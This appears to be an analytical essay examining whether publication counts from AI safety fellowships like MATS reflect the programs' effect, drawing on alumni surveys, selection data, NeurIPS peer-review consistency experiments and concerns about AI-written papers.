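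In the discussion of that report, one commenter wanted newcomers to be warned that research within the current paradigm is "inevitably streetlighting", even though it offers more feedback and funding. Another replied that a topic is only dark until somebody builds a streetlight there, and that useful discoveries often start with a simple experiment and an unexpected result. They agreed that empirical research shouldn't be the only approach, but disagreed about whether funders should move a lot of money from existing research to newcomers who want to work on the core problems independently.

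MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. MATS now described Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. It added that training people to set research agendas may do more for the field than training more people to work on existing ones. If these employers are right, a program that selects for quick empirical papers may be training people for work that AI systems will soon do. The forecast is uncertain, though. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, its author said MATS hadn't formally checked.

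The interviews also suggest that papers may shape fellows' choices less than the incentive argument assumes. Employers said they learned far more about someone from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from publications. They also found three-month projects often too short to show whether a fellow could work without close supervision. A fellow who knew this might care more about impressing a mentor than about meeting a conference deadline. That wouldn't necessarily help conceptual work, since the mentor may want experiments too.

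### Other explanations for an empirical shift

If MATS's fellows moved further towards experiments, that alone wouldn't show that paper counts had caused the change, because other factors would push the program the same way. Employers ask for people who can run experiments, and MATS can only offer the research that its mentors do. AI systems have also become capable enough for researchers to test ideas they could once only discuss. Carlsmith points this out for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

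Comparing programs also doesn't show whether counting papers pulls them towards empirical research. ERA publishes no paper count, and a policy researcher wrote in 2024 that about two thirds of its fellows that year were to work on governance. This is consistent with counting having that effect. But the focus on governance could instead explain the missing count, because a program whose fellows mostly write about policy has few conference papers to count and little reason to advertise them.

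Better evidence would come from the programs' selection decisions. MATS could publish its advisors' reasons for rejecting mentors, with names removed, so that readers could see how often the advisors cited a lack of likely publications. It would also help to know whether a program's choices changed soon after it began advertising its paper counts, while the supply of mentors and the demand from employers stayed about the same.

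## What the data show about paper counts as evidence of a program's effect

A paper count is evidence of a training program's effect only if the program helped produce the papers. The data on this come mostly from MATS, which surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025 and keeps records of how it selects fellows. These data show how much selection and timing can change the count, but they can't establish how many papers MATS caused.

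### Would fellows have published anyway?

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%. MATS also reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

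That 78% is presumably a share of the 49 or so respondents who had published, since only 68% of those who replied had published anything. That would be about 38 people, or a quarter of all the alumni of those programs. "Possibly" is also a weak word, because someone who sees a one-in-five chance that the paper wouldn't exist without MATS could truthfully choose it. Far fewer alumni reported a faster or better paper. 10% said MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said the quality was "much higher".

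The publication rate for all alumni could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of those who didn't reply had published, to about 85%, if all of them had.

A bigger problem is that respondents had to guess what they would have done without the program. Thirteen of the 60 fellows in the Summer 2023 program told MATS that they would probably have done mentored research somewhere else. Ten of the thirteen were students, who might well have produced a paper from that research too. Gratitude could also lead respondents to overstate the program's effect. One called MATS the most significant event of their life, apart from reading a well-known series of LessWrong essays. Fellows could also understate the effect if they take credit for projects their mentors had planned.

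A better test would compare fellows with applicants who just missed out. The two groups should have similar ability and motivation, so a difference in what they later publish would mostly reflect the program. MATS seems to have the records for this comparison. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated May 10, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, about 120 received offers and another 63 or so went on a waitlist. The analyses are unsigned, and their link to MATS has to be inferred from the data, which include applications, mentors' evaluations and alumni surveys.

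Suppose 60% of the 120 people with offers publish within two years, and 45% of the 63 people on the waitlist do. The 15-point difference would suggest that about a quarter of the fellows who published would not have done so without MATS. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 30 points, so one cohort would not be enough.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out also has practical difficulties. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, one of the 31 analyses, about 26% of applicants for that cohort had applied before. Some people who narrowly miss out will therefore become fellows later, which would make the program look less effective than it is. Others will join a similar fellowship, in which case the comparison measures what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is arguably what a funder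 wants to know.

### Selecting people who already publish

Without such a comparison, there is a serious possibility that the program selected people who would have published anyway. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another of the analyses, matches applications to a tracker of alumni publications. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score was the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow later published. The overview recommends that MATS keep asking reviewers to score publication records.

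Selecting fellows on their publication record may be a sensible way to find good researchers, but it makes the paper count harder to interpret. Suppose that, whether or not they attend the program, 70% of people with earlier papers will publish again within two years and 30% of people without any will publish their first. If 20% of fellows have earlier papers, 38% of the cohort will publish. If the program raises that share to 60% by giving publication record more weight in admissions, 54% will publish. The program will look more productive only because it admitted more people who were already likely to publish. Reporting the rate separately for fellows with and without earlier papers would remove much of this problem, though the groups could still differ in other ways.

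The evidence that applications predict publication is weaker than the models' scores suggest. The four models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above one who didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models were tested on the same fellows whose data were used to build them, and according to the analysis, scores would probably be lower for new fellows. The groups were also small, with 21 to 87 fellows, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were between 0.54 and 0.59, barely above chance. Earlier publications probably do predict later ones, but these models are too imprecise to estimate how much of the paper count is due to selection.

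Mentors' ratings don't isolate the program's effect any better than paper counts do. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the application accounts for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. The rest could come from the program, but it could also come from a good match with a mentor, a lucky choice of project or noise in the ratings.

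### Why cohorts are hard to compare

MATS cohort 9.0 was the last one before summer 2026. In the May 2026 analysis, 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 (14%) had a tracked publication, compared with 31 of 33 (94%) in the group labeled 6.1. (A second table on the same page lists 13 for cohort 9.0 instead of 12.) These two figures alone could mislead a reader into thinking the program had become much less effective.

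Much of the gap comes from how the analysis assigns fellows to cohorts. It counts each fellow only in the latest cohort they joined, and it treats the extension phase that followed program 6.0 as a separate cohort, 6.1. The 6.0 group is therefore mostly people who stopped after the main program. Cohort 9.0 has no separate extension group yet, so it should be compared with 6.0 and 6.1 together.

| Program | Main program only | Extension phase | Both groups |
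|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | – | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Combining the groups lowers the figure for program 6 from 94% to 76%. The remaining 62-point gap is probably due mostly to time, since fellows in 6.0 had about two years to publish and those in 9.0 had about six months. Changes in mentors, projects or selection could account for some of the gap. Time isn't the only factor, because fellows from program 5 had the longest to publish but did so less often than those from programs 6 and 7. The filing rule may partly explain this, because anyone who returned for a later program no longer counts towards program 5.

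Extension fellows published more often than the others in all four programs where the analysis separates them, by 10 to 32 percentage points. Some of that difference is presumably an effect of their extra months of funded research. But MATS also selected them. For the Spring 2024 extension, it accepted 72% of 50 applicants based on their mentors' endorsements, their success in finding independent funding and the quality of their research plans. A fellow whose project was already going well would have done better on all of these. The comparison therefore can't show how many papers the extension produced, and a paper count can't show this for the main program either.

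Across all nine groups, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) had at least one tracked publication. MATS's advertised totals work out to 0.34 publications per person. These figures can both be right because fellows share papers, though the tracker and the totals may also count different things.

The figures closest to a count of conference papers come from a survey that MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The analysis uses 106 of the 123 replies. Its cohort percentages imply that about 68 people (64%) had any publication since MATS and about 35 (33%) had a paper at a top-tier conference. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis also counts missing answers as "no", which lowers the figures. The results also depend on how long alumni have had to publish. About 7 of the 10 respondents from program 5 had a top-tier paper, compared with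 6 of the 33 from program 8.

The table itself may also be unreliable. It puts about four fifths of respondents at frontier AI companies, including all 18 from the newest extension group. That seems much too high, and some answers may have been coded wrongly.

### Do acceptance and citations track quality?

Even if alumni wrote their papers because of a program, the count is informative only if reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. NeurIPS has twice tested whether its reviewers agree with each other.

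In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs had two independent committees review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

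The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers to find out whether a more than fivefold rise in annual submissions since 2014 had made reviewing worse. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The other committee would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers, much as in 2014, so there was no sign that the process had become noisier.

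Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. When the chairs asked the people in charge of those decisions about the papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviewers who had given them higher scores, which may have distorted the results a little. The experiments are now old, but a simulation in *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in ICLR's reviews, matches the 2021 rate of disagreement.

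This noise matters more for a fellow than for a program. Suppose a program submits 40 papers and gets 10 accepted. At the 2021 rates, a second committee would accept about five of those ten and about 15% of the thirty rejected papers, for a total of nine or ten, and usually between 7 and 12. The program's count would hardly change, but about half of the fellows with an accepted paper would have it rejected. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging individual researchers by their number of top-tier papers, and add that early-career researchers are the most exposed.

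Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked citations about seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate significantly with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left little variation. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for those the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

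Citations are an imperfect test, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, because influential papers can be wrong and useful papers can go uncited. Still, acceptance seems to be reasonable evidence that a paper isn't bad but weak evidence that it will matter much. Counting only papers chosen for talks or spotlights doesn't solve this problem. In 2021, of the papers that two committees both reviewed, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

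### Papers that AI helped to write

Both experiments took place before AI systems could write a whole paper. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, the journal editor Lemire (2026) recalls that a paper used to take massive effort, and that even a highly productive professor might write five solid ones a year. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman's warning that it is now easy to generate a plausible paper without doing any research.

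Reviewers might catch an empty paper, but they have less reason to reject a correct and important one that its authors don't understand. Such papers are the main worry of the committee for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. A paper like that may be a real contribution, so a program has some right to count it, but it is hardly evidence that the program trained a researcher.

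The same document puts ICLR's submissions at 60,000 for 2027, up from 12,000 two years earlier. If that is right, they tripled in the last year despite the new cap per author. This growth makes counts from different years hard to compare, though it doesn't show how many of the papers AI wrote. If ICLR accepts the same share as before, it will accept about three times as many papers. If it accepts the same number, the acceptance rate will fall to about 9%, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would probably make decisions more arbitrary.

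STOC is trying several remedies for its 2027 meeting. It limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with authors' names attached, and requires authors to explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

Employers may stop counting papers as well. In *How Will We Judge?*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) recommends a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works by a candidate dated July 2026 or later, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Fortnow points out that researchers were already writing papers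 just good enough to get accepted before AI made it easier, and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality first.

Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few chosen publications, though the practice is far from universal. Where applicants submit only three papers, a fourth doesn't help a fellow's application, but it still adds one to the program's total.

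Looking closely at a few works would also suit a program whose results are very uneven. After the Summer 2023 program, a reader suggested to MATS that one to five of its 60 fellows might account for most of its impact. A MATS staff member found this plausible and wanted to investigate it further. MATS also expected to have more impact through its fellows' later careers than through their research in the program, and some mentors told fellows to worry less about output and change direction often to develop better judgment. In the 2024 survey, one respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If so, that may matter more than dozens of papers, but a count of publications would not include it.
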